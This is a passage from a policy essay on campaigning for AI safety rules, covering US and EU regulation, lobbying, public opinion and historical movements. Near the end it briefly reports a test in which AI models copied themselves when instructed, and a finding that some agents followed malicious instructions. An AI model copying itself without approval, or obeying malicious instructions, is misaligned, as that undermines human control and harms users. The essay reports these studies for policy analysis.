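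It is harder to say whether a system exists. An ordinary licensing scheme has published criteria, a deadline and some way to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the arrangement as arbitrary licensing applied after the fact. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* similarly describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* interprets this as the administration's usual preference for broad executive discretion more than a conversion to safety.

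The order's content suggests influences other than the safety advocates who had spent years asking for government testing before release. It concentrates on cyberattacks, the concern of security agencies, and the evidence of that danger had become hard to ignore in April, when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Trump had reportedly declined to sign an earlier draft with a 90-day review, which suggests that officials who wanted testing and officials who wanted speed compromised on 30 days.

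The motive for the action against Anthropic is even less clear. A report from Amazon, a major investor in the company, apparently prompted it. But the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models, and had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Officials may have feared the model, wanted to punish its maker, or both. Because the test is classified and the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot check whether a company on better terms with the administration would also have been stopped if its model had produced the same results.

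The episode also complicates the contrast between open and centralised systems. A few officials in Washington, once persuaded, stopped a leading product within days, much as Risse-Kappen would expect in a centralised state. They reversed the decision in under three weeks.

### How safety duties entered the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but set no specific duties for general-purpose models. Campaigners, including the Future of Life Institute, argued that this left out the systems that many others would depend on, and in 2022 member governments began to add clauses on general-purpose systems. ChatGPT's release that November made the gap obvious. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding duties on the companies that build such models.

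The duties nearly disappeared in the final negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral, a French developer with a former digital minister among its advisers, and Germany's Aleph Alpha had both lobbied hard against strict rules. But the law needed Parliament's consent, and Parliament's negotiators refused to drop the duties. The December compromise gave every developer some documentation duties and limited the stricter duties on systemic risk to developers of the most powerful models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into that group unless its developer shows otherwise.

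Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* says advocates working within regulatory bodies championed the act's requirements for transparency and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It helped these advocates that the argument and some of the wording existed before ChatGPT. China's internet regulator could move quickly in 2023 for much the same reason.

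Transformer also calls such victories fragile. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of large European companies asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, then proposed a delay that November in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that duties for "high-risk" systems, many of which were due in August 2026, will now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

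The companies had a reasonable case for a delay, because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. The delay also mattered less for catastrophic risk than it appeared from the headlines. It covered systems used in areas such as hiring, policing and medical devices, and did not change the safety duties, explained in the code of practice, on the largest general-purpose models.

The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, a subject that had caused public outrage. Legislators tightened the rule voters were watching while postponing those followed mainly by specialists, which is close to what Culpepper's theory predicts. Relying on a technical duty with a distant starting date is therefore risky, because legislators may postpone it before it takes effect.

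### Briefing British parliamentarians

The British campaign group ControlAI approaches legislators one at a time. Its staff write to members of both houses of Parliament, meet them briefly to explain the risk of losing control of AI, and ask them to support a public statement. They have briefed more than 140 parliamentarians. By December 2025, more than 100, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, had backed the campaign's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

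That is around 7 per cent of the two houses, which is impressive for a small organisation on a subject many of those members had barely considered, and good evidence of access. But Parliament has still passed no law on the subject, even though Labour's 2024 manifesto, which came before most of these signatures, promised binding rules for the handful of companies with the most powerful models.

Backbenchers risk very little by signing. Ministers control most of the time for debating bills, and a peer's private bill to create an AI regulator has stalled without their support. Better signs of progress would be an amendment that goes to a vote, a minister who gives a date, or a signatory who joins the government and still holds the same view. That last possibility is the best argument for the method, because British ministers come from Parliament and some of today's backbenchers will be in office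 when a crisis arrives. The campaign's value may therefore not show for years.

### What officials think

Most evidence about officials' views comes from the few who speak in public. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials in American counties, cities and townships for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. They surveyed 524 officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

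Agreement that government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent. The rise was largest among Republicans, from 43 to 68 per cent, while agreement among Democrats rose from 75 to 84 per cent. On another question, 72 per cent favoured rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. But only 30 per cent felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI in their own jobs, while 52 per cent felt they were not.

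The officials had no say over frontier models, and the survey is more than three years old. Officials who agree that government should regulate AI also may not back any particular bill. Still, the results suggest that many politicians need a text and an explanation more than they need to be won over, which favours the patient briefing that ControlAI does.

### Lobbying and election money

Direct lobbying is fairly cheap, and much larger sums go into elections. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying the US government in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Super PACs, committees that can spend without limit as long as they do not coordinate with candidates, put $79 million of AI money into 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

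One of the two main networks, Leading the Future, wants light national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, which also has a commercial interest in the rules.

Their biggest fight was over Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, by Stan's figures. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten the author of a safety law, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and held similar views on it.

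After that the networks grew cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most they spent on any such race was in South Carolina, supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate, who lost. Stan puts that spending at $4.8 million, and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, at nearly $4.1 million. Public First had one clear success, in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 opposing a Republican congressman who lost his seat. In Alabama it spent $960,000 helping a Republican win a primary, but he lost in November.

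None of this measures the effect of the money well. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and a national swing would have beaten many of the Republicans whoever paid for their advertisements. Win rates can also overstate the effect of the money when a network backs favourites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examines Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which the AI networks modelled themselves. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent, but it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

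The money may matter most by deterring legislators, an effect that election results can't show. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent on defeating Bores might decide not to sponsor a similar bill. White argues that such networks get much of their power from fear, and that the defeats of 2026 have reduced that fear. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The number of legislators who sponsor or cosponsor AI bills in 2027 will show whether they agree.

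### Asking a court instead

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The groups want a judge to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

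In a lawsuit, one judge can issue an order without a bill's sponsor, a legislative majority or a governor's signature, but the legal obstacles are serious. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under California's main unfair-competition law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, which is difficult when the main harm is a future catastrophe. A 2023 ruling by the state's supreme court helps somewhat, since it let an association sue over the staff time it had spent responding to an insurer's policy. The defendants will probably also argue that the legislature considered these risks in SB 53 and chose to require disclosure rather than prohibit the practice.

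Climate campaigners have won similarly ambitious cases. In 2019 the Dutch supreme court ordered the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 per cent below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. But the court could rely on human rights law and on a range of cuts that climate scientists and governments had already endorsed. Judges in San Francisco have no agreed figure for how capable an AI model may safely become, and they may be reluctant to set one.

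The plaintiffs could gain something even if they lose. If the case survives early attempts to dismiss it, the companies may have to hand over internal documents about the risks they foresaw. Legislators and journalists could use these documents if the court makes them public. An early defeat on the merits would do more harm, because companies would cite it whenever anyone tried the same argument again.

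## Public opinion and mass campaigns in democracies

Voters in a democracy can remove a government, so politicians should have a strong reason to do what most people want. Political scientists have argued for years about how often they do. The answer matters to anyone planning to spend money on changing public opinion about AI.

### Does policy follow public opinion?

The best-known evidence that public opinion mostly doesn't influence policy comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). Gilens had collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular policy change, and had checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question, he estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income. Gilens and Page used the 50th percentile to represent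 the average citizen and the 90th as a proxy for economic elites, and added the positions of 43 prominent interest groups. They then used regression to estimate how well each group's views predicted the outcome with the others' views held constant.

Gilens and Page found that affluent people and business groups had substantial influence, while average citizens had "little or no independent influence". They found that average citizens still got much of what they wanted, but mainly when richer people wanted it too.

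Richer people nearly always wanted the same policies as the middle. Support at the 50th and 90th income percentiles has a correlation of 0.94, which makes it hard for a regression to separate the two groups' influence. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6 per cent of the policies. On the 185 policies where the majorities disagreed, the rich got their way on 98 and the middle on 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rich did have more success in getting changes adopted. The government adopted 37 per cent of the changes that only the rich wanted, compared with 26 per cent of those that only the middle wanted.

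"Rich" also overstates how well off these people are. The data don't cover billionaires, and a family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, roughly what two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together.

Other critics challenged the statistics. Bashir (2015) used a simulation to argue that the method would underestimate average citizens' influence even if that influence were substantial, and Gilens and Page disputed the simulation in a published reply. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, argued that even where the middle class and the rich differed, policy ended up about where it would have been if politicians had followed only the middle class.

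The newest reply is the most damaging. Gilens had earlier tried to get around the overlap by keeping only policies on which support among two income groups differed by more than 10 points. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) shows that this produces Simpson's paradox, where a trend that holds within two sets of cases disappears when they are pooled. Among policies that the rich liked more than the poor did, those with more support from the poor were more likely to pass, and the same was true among policies that the rich liked less. But the policies that the rich liked more passed more often overall, and these tended to have less support among the poor. In the pooled data the two effects cancel out, so the views of the poor seem not to matter.

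The data show that policy tracks the public as a whole. Public support predicted adoption at least as well as the positions of business groups did. Enns does not claim to have shown that all income groups have equal influence. In his simulations, even a corrected analysis couldn't distinguish a government that listened to everyone from one that listened only to the rich. In a 2026 exchange on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Gelman objected that the very rich surely still have far more influence than anyone else. Enns agreed, and said only that these data can't measure that influence.

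Ordinary Americans probably do have some influence on policy, despite the famous claim that they have none, but politicians don't always do what most people want. Matsusaka (2025) notes that in studies of specific policies, policy matches majority opinion only about half the time, though he found that legislators voted with the majority 66 per cent of the time. *Economic inequality and political responsiveness*, a systematic review, found that the bias towards richer citizens seems weaker in the United States than in other developed democracies.

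Pollsters mostly ask about policies that politicians are already discussing, so even a strong link between opinion and policy is weak evidence that the public can put a neglected danger such as AI on the agenda. Some voters will also have taken their opinions from politicians, as happened with common security in West Germany.

### Why attention matters more than a large majority

In April 2013, four months after the Sandy Hook school shooting, about nine in ten Americans told pollsters they wanted background checks on all gun buyers. A Senate proposal to extend the checks got 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed. Opponents were a small minority, but many of them would vote, donate or telephone a senator over guns alone, while most supporters would not.

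Legislators care more about how voters might act at the next election than about what they would tell a pollster. If two thirds of voters want AI regulation but choose a candidate based on the cost of living, a legislator can safely ignore their views on AI. Once an issue becomes salient, rivals can campaign on it, journalists start asking legislators how they voted, and quiet lobbying gets harder, which is consistent with Culpepper's argument about business power.

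Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found support for this when they compared American states in 2012. Policy was more likely to match majority opinion on issues that got more attention. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a later study of immigration and healthcare policy, found that states were also more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was larger. All seven issues it covered were already salient, so the two findings together suggest that a large majority helps most once people are paying attention.

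### Clean air in London and Washington

For five days in December 1952, cold, still air trapped coal smoke over London. Early estimates put the deaths at about 4,000, and a later one at up to 12,000. The government was slow to respond. Harold Macmillan, the minister responsible for housing, told colleagues in 1953 that they could not do very much but could "seem to be very busy".

Newspapers and MPs kept pressing the government, which appointed a committee under the engineer Hugh Beaver. The committee recommended controls on smoke from homes as well as factories. When ministers hesitated, a Conservative backbencher, Gerald Nabarro, introduced a bill, then withdrew it once the government promised to legislate. The Clean Air Act, passed in 1956, banned dark smoke from chimneys, let councils create zones where people could burn only smokeless fuel, and helped householders pay to convert their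 fireplaces.

The smog clearly came before the Act, and each step between them is on record. But the public did not act alone, since an expert committee wrote most of the policy and a backbencher forced the government to act. It is hard to say how much of the later improvement in air quality came from the Act, because people were already switching from coal to gas and electricity. Councils moved at very different speeds, and another smog killed hundreds of Londoners in December 1962.

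In the United States, public concern about pollution rose in the late 1960s without any single disaster causing it. When Gallup asked Americans to pick the three national problems that most needed the government's attention, 17 per cent included air and water pollution in 1965 and 53 per cent did in 1970. About 20 million people joined rallies and lessons across the country on the first Earth Day, 22 April 1970. The House passed a clean air bill that June by 374 votes to 1, the Senate passed a stronger one in September by 73 to 0, and President Nixon signed the final act on 31 December.

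Public attention probably made the act stricter, but Earth Day can't have started it, since Nixon had proposed clean air legislation in February. Nixon expected that Senator Edmund Muskie might run against him in 1972, and each wanted to look like the stronger defender of the environment. In May, Ralph Nader's consumer group published a report in which it accused Muskie of being soft on industry. Muskie's bill then became much tougher, and the final act required new cars to cut their main emissions by 90 per cent within about five years. Beijing's smog of 2013 had a similar effect on an existing plan.

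In *Every Day Is Earth Day* (2023), Daniel Hungerman and Vivek Moorthy tested whether Earth Day 1970 had an effect by comparing places where rain kept people at home with places where it did not. Where the weather was unusually bad that day, people were less supportive of environmental protection 10 to 20 years later, especially those who had been of school age in 1970. Those places also had higher carbon monoxide levels afterwards. Because the weather on one day is close to random, this is better evidence than most for the effect of a mass event, though it measures local attitudes and pollution, not the vote in Congress.

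Public attention soon moved elsewhere. By 1972 the economist Anthony Downs was using the environment as his main example of an "issue-attention cycle", in which alarm gives way to boredom once people notice what a solution costs. The law kept working after the alarm faded because it contained deadlines, health-based limits and a right for citizens to sue. Carmakers won several delays, but emissions of the main air pollutants still fell by more than three quarters between 1970 and 2020. A campaign that gets its demands into a statute while public attention is high does not need to sustain that attention for decades.

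### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign had to mobilise people against a war that hadn't happened, while clean air campaigners could point to pollution people could see. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea was simple enough to put to a town meeting, and hundreds of New England towns voted for it. On 12 June 1982 as many as a million people marched in New York. That November voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states that had one on the ballot.

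The freeze movement achieved less in Congress. The House rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983, after opponents had added conditions that greatly weakened it. Later that month the House voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile, with support from some members who had voted for the freeze. The Senate rejected the freeze in October, and a year later Reagan won 49 states. The movement did help change what Congress would fund. In 1985 legislators limited the MX to 50 missiles, half of what Reagan wanted, and restricted tests of anti-satellite weapons.

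In polls, more than 70 per cent of Americans supported a nuclear freeze, but support fell far below half when pollsters added that the Soviet Union might be able to cheat.

Historians disagree about how much the antinuclear movement influenced Reagan. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a history of the worldwide disarmament movement, gives it much of the credit for his turn towards negotiation. Jeffrey Knopf argues more narrowly that the nuclear freeze campaign helped push the administration into opening strategic arms talks in 1982. Beth Fischer instead traces the turn to the autumn of 1983, when Reagan learned how frightened Soviet leaders were of an American attack. Paul Lettow argues that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons for decades and needed no persuading. On this view, his missile defence plan of March 1983 followed from his own convictions, though some of his advisers also liked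 it as an answer to the freeze campaign.

Knopf's version seems the best supported. The talks opened when the movement was at its height, and officials openly worried about losing Congress. The big treaties came later and needed Gorbachev, so the movement deserves much less credit for them. Public and private persuasion are also hard to separate. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, in November 1983, but Reagan may have been its most important viewer. He had seen an advance copy in October and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed.

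The nuclear freeze campaign shows that people will march against a disaster that hasn't happened yet, at least if they can picture it. The marchers had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and governments were visibly installing the missiles. The public has no independent way to measure progress against a future danger. Anyone in London could see whether the smoke was clearing, but only specialists could judge whether a freeze would make war less likely, so the administration could tell voters that more missiles would make them safer. Unlike smoke control, a freeze also depended on a rival power. AI campaigners face both difficulties, and few people can picture losing control of AI as clearly as they could picture a mushroom cloud.

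### What voters thought about AI in late 2026

In the most careful recent poll, the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults from a randomly recruited panel on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Around eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

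That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the question mentioned no drawback to human control and hardly anyone opposes it. People answer differently when a question includes a trade-off. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll from the same month in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Concern about China now has the same role in this debate that concern about the Soviet Union had in the debate over the nuclear freeze.

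Pollsters with very different politics have found similar support for regulating AI in general. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a project that advises progressives, found that 66 per cent wanted more regulation and 12 per cent wanted less. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from a firm popular with conservatives, found that nearly two thirds of voters supported government regulation. A Reuters/Ipsos poll, summarised in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), found that most voters wanted new rules and thought that both the administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly. In Britain, 72 per cent of respondents to the Ada Lovelace Institute's most recent survey before late 2025 said that laws and regulation would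 make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in 2023.

Fewer polls ask about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building it, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Sixty-four per cent said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. The institute had a stake in the answer, and most respondents had probably never thought about the question. Still, the result is close to what AP-NORC found a year later with a more neutrally worded question about speed.

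The biggest change is in salience. Navigator asks people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 11 per cent in August 2026, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in October, when it was level with crime and taxes. It was still far behind inflation (61 per cent), jobs and the economy (44 per cent) and healthcare (41 per cent). In 1970, 53 per cent of people chose pollution on a question that allowed only three choices. AI is some way from putting politicians under that sort of pressure, but it could get there within a year or two if its share keeps growing as it did that autumn.

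It is less clear what people want the government to do. When Navigator asked people for their top two concerns, 44 per cent picked safety and security, ahead of the economy and the effects on society at 35 per cent each. But the safety option covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity, so people worried about scams and people worried about extinction would both have chosen it.

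Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed an American survey from 2023 and found that people who saw more risk in AI, and people who trusted the government more, were more likely to support both slowing AI down and banning some of it. These correlations suggest that campaigners will struggle to persuade voters who fear AI but also distrust Washington, though they don't prove that frightening people would raise support. In Navigator's poll, 48 per cent put independent experts among the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, and 33 per cent chose a new federal agency, so a law that gives outside experts a formal role may win support more easily.

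### Protests, open letters and data centres

Demonstrations about catastrophic AI risk have been small. PauseAI, which wants an international halt to the training of the most powerful models, forbids its members to break the law. Its American director, Holly Elmore, has said that the people who understand the issue best tend not to like protesting. In September 2025 Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, partly because he thought one-day protests were too easy to ignore. He got press coverage, but the company did not stop its work. A photograph published with Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small group with signs outside City Hall a year later, before a New York City Council hearing on AI safety.

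Confrontational tactics can draw attention to a cause while making the protesters themselves unpopular. Transformer cites research by Social Change Lab on Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads in 2021. The public disliked them, but more moderate groups working on home insulation then found it easier to be heard. Violence carries greater risks for a movement. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a reported threat from someone linked to the group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence immediately, knowing how much a single attack could damage them.

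The Future of Life Institute's open statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Signatories ranged from Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and the total passed 100,000 within days. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by September 2026 even leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Trump rejected the idea because of China, and no government adopted a ban. The statement may have made it easier for executives to call for a slowdown, but a year of rapid progress in AI did too.

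Public pressure has changed some decisions about AI and algorithms, though all were narrower than catastrophic-risk policy. In August 2020 an algorithm lowered nearly 40 per cent of the A-level grades that teachers in England had predicted for their pupils. Students protested outside the education ministry, and the government dropped the algorithm four days after the results came out. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters struck for almost five months and won contract terms on how studios may use AI. In May 2025 OpenAI abandoned a plan to remove its non-profit parent's control over the business, after former employees, charities and prominent academics wrote open letters against it.

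OpenAI's reversal is the case closest to catastrophic risk, since the non-profit's control was meant to keep safety ahead of profit. The letters were addressed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal authority over the restructuring. OpenAI said it changed course after talks with both offices and with civic leaders. The campaign probably helped, mainly because it appealed to two officials who could block the plan.

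The largest movement against AI opposes data centres, which use a great deal of electricity and sometimes water, and can be noisy. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a huge data centre after hundreds of residents turned up to object. The next month Google withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis minutes before the council was due to vote on it. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition, counted $98 billion worth of American projects that opponents had helped to block or delay in the second quarter of 2025, though about three quarters of that total was delayed rather than blocked. By the autumn of 2026 data centres were a prominent issue in major election races.

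As with the clean air campaigns, people can see the problem for themselves, in the building site and their electricity bills, and a local council has the power to reject the project. But most of the residents aren't trying to prevent loss of control, and a developer turned down at one site usually moves to another. The Tucson developer continued its project outside the city limits. Enough refusals could slow AI down by making computing power scarcer, but they could also push construction towards places with weaker rules, and they don't make the models in existing data centres safer.

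### Which messages persuade people

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophic risks from AI made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about the harms AI is already causing. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three experiments in which they randomly showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or AI's benefits. Every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. The experiments tested a claim by some researchers who work on bias, surveillance and jobs, who have long complained that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

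This is good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, because the sample was large and the researchers had published their plan beforehand. It doesn't settle whether concern about catastrophic risks crowds out present harms in newspapers or in Congress, where limited space and time make it harder to attend to both than it is for an individual.

In an experiment by Tobias Heinrich and Christopher Witko (2024), cited by Bullock and colleagues, describing AI as a threat to jobs raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. But people persuaded by this message may want retraining schemes or a tax on automation, and have no interest in tests for dangerous capabilities.

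Evidence on how long the effects last comes mainly from other subjects. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby gave Americans newspaper opinion pieces on topics such as taxes and climate policy. Roughly 65 to 70 per cent of readers agreed with the author, compared with about half of those who had read nothing. Around half of that effect had gone after ten days, but most of the rest remained after a month. In a 2022 study by Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood, articles about climate science made people's beliefs more accurate, but the gains soon faded, and a sceptical opinion piece could eliminate them.

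Opposition probably explains part of the difference. Few people were arguing against an opinion piece on transport spending in the month after someone read it, whereas AI companies and their election committees have the money to argue back for years. A campaigner who measures opinion five minutes after showing people an advertisement will therefore overestimate what it can do, and should pay for a second survey at least a month later.

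### Where public support goes to waste

Support for AI regulation is still mostly shallow, though less so than a year ago. One sign of shallow support is that many more people favour a policy than rank it among their priorities. In October 2026, 66 per cent favoured AI regulation, but only 21 per cent ranked it among their priorities. Shallow support also drops sharply when pollsters mention a drawback, as it did when they mentioned Soviet cheating and does when they mention China. Whether people write to their representatives or change their vote is better evidence of how deep support is than either of these poll results.

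Other campaigns fail because legislators can't tell what law to write. Most people share the goal of keeping AI under human control, but a bill needs to name a company, a duty and a penalty. The nuclear freeze had a simple slogan, but it was vague enough that members of Congress could vote for it and for new missiles in the same month. The warning sign in polls is strong support for "regulation" with no majority for any specific rule. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks AI's scattered critics could agree on a common aim if they met regularly. The writer Anton Leicht doubts it, and expects a broad movement to end up with misguided proposals. The evidence so far favours Leicht, since screenwriters, neighbours of data centres and people worried about extinction have each mostly pursued their own demands.

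Public anger about AI may also produce laws that don't address catastrophic risk. Politicians who want to be seen acting on AI can ban fake nude images or restrict children's chatbots, which are both worthwhile and much easier than passing laws on catastrophic risk. Advocates can spot this by comparing voters' stated concerns with the bills legislators pass. If fear of AI keeps rising but each new law deals with electricity prices or child safety, the fear is not producing policy on catastrophic risk.

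Partisan sorting occurs when voters adopt their party's position on an issue until the issue divides the parties. It can make a law nearly impossible to pass in the US Senate even if overall support does not change.

| Autumn 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI is developing too fast** (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| **Want more regulation of AI** (Navigator Research) | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
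| **More anxious than hopeful about AI** (Navigator Research) | 46% | 34% | 12 points |

By these figures, AI had become somewhat partisan by late 2026, but not in the way climate change is. Majorities in both parties wanted more regulation and thought AI was moving too fast, and similar shares of each wanted the government to keep AI under human control. The parties differed over what to give up for safety. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats on the environment. Ortutay and Sanders also found that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, though questions that name him usually split people by party whatever the subject.

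Polls differ on which party benefits from AI as an issue. Rasmussen found that Democrats had a significant advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. Rasmussen surveyed voters and AP-NORC surveyed all adults, which may explain part of the difference, and AP-NORC let respondents choose neither party. The AP-NORC result suggests that neither party has a clear advantage yet.

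That could change quickly. No senator voted against the Clean Air Act in 1970, but within a few decades environmental policy had become one of the most partisan subjects in American politics. Politicians, donors and commentators largely led the shift, and their supporters followed. A partisan split over AI will therefore probably show up in congressional votes before it shows up in polls. If Republican legislators who backed AI safety bills in 2025 and 2026 start voting against similar ones, their voters are likely to move in the same direction.

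## What advocates can do from outside the country

Most organisations that campaign on catastrophic risk from AI are Western. At home they can brief legislators, buy advertisements and march. In China foreigners can do almost none of this, and Chinese colleagues who help them bear most of the risk. Foreigners can still do research with Chinese scientists, publish evidence and meet people who advise the government.

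### What Chinese law allows

The main limit on foreign advocates is China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations, in force since 1 January 2017. A foreign group can open an office in mainland China if it finds an approved Chinese sponsor and registers with the police. Otherwise it can file to run a temporary activity of up to a year with a Chinese partner, which must be a public body or a registered social organisation, not a company. The group may not raise money in China, or carry out or fund "political activities", a term the law does not define. Paying a Chinese organisation to lobby for an AI bill would very probably count as one.

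The law makes an exception for foreign universities and research institutes in science and engineering, which follow separate rules when they work with Chinese counterparts. This matters for AI safety because a computer science department running an experiment with Tsinghua faces less legal risk than a campaign group holding a workshop there.

Secrecy law is harder to plan around because it is vague. Since July 2023 the counter-espionage law has covered any documents or data related to "national security and interests", as well as state secrets. The state secrets law, revised in 2024, also protects "work secrets", meaning unclassified official information that could do harm if leaked. An unpublished draft rule or an internal reference report could fall under these laws, so a foreigner should never ask for one. Rules from 2021 also forbid sharing information about undisclosed flaws in network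 products with foreign organisations other than the manufacturer. Joint security testing of AI systems could easily uncover such flaws.

Foreigners often escape the consequences of work that gets their Chinese colleagues arrested. In 1998 police arrested Hua Di, a Chinese missile specialist who had written about China's missiles with a Stanford scholar. A court sentenced him to 15 years, later reduced to ten, for leaking state secrets, although his Stanford colleagues said he had used published sources. In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and held five of its Chinese employees for about two years.

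AI safety is a much less sensitive subject than missiles, and well-known Chinese scientists regularly attend foreign meetings about it. But a scientist can lose a committee seat or permission to travel long before the police get involved. Foreign partners should say who is paying, let Chinese colleagues decide what to publish under their names, and keep private remarks private. They should also be careful with their own publicity, because a Western charity that tells its donors it has "influenced Chinese policy" through a named professor may put that professor in danger. This makes the charity's work hard to evaluate, since it often should not publish the evidence donors would most like to see.

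### The channels that remain open

Technical evidence is the easiest kind of help to provide from abroad. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a researcher in another country can test those models without permission. The researcher can then release the code so that Chinese laboratories can repeat the test.

In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI models could copy themselves, a danger that Western developers had already begun to study. The researchers gave one model from Meta and one from Alibaba software to run commands on a computer, and told each to make a working copy of itself. Meta's model succeeded in half of its trials and Alibaba's in 90 per cent. The test was fairly easy, since the models were following instructions and nobody was trying to stop them. It therefore doesn't show that either would escape on its own. But because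 Chinese researchers got this result with a Chinese model, it is hard to dismiss as foreign scaremongering.

In a September 2025 test, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average twelve times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. This was useful to any Chinese engineer. But Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI, which gave Chinese officials an excuse to dismiss them as sales talk.

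Senior scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao also meet directly at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in Britain in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Six months later, China's first AI safety framework described the danger of an AI copying itself. The timing is consistent with the dialogues having influenced the framework, but some of the Chinese participants were already advising their government and may have brought the same idea to both.

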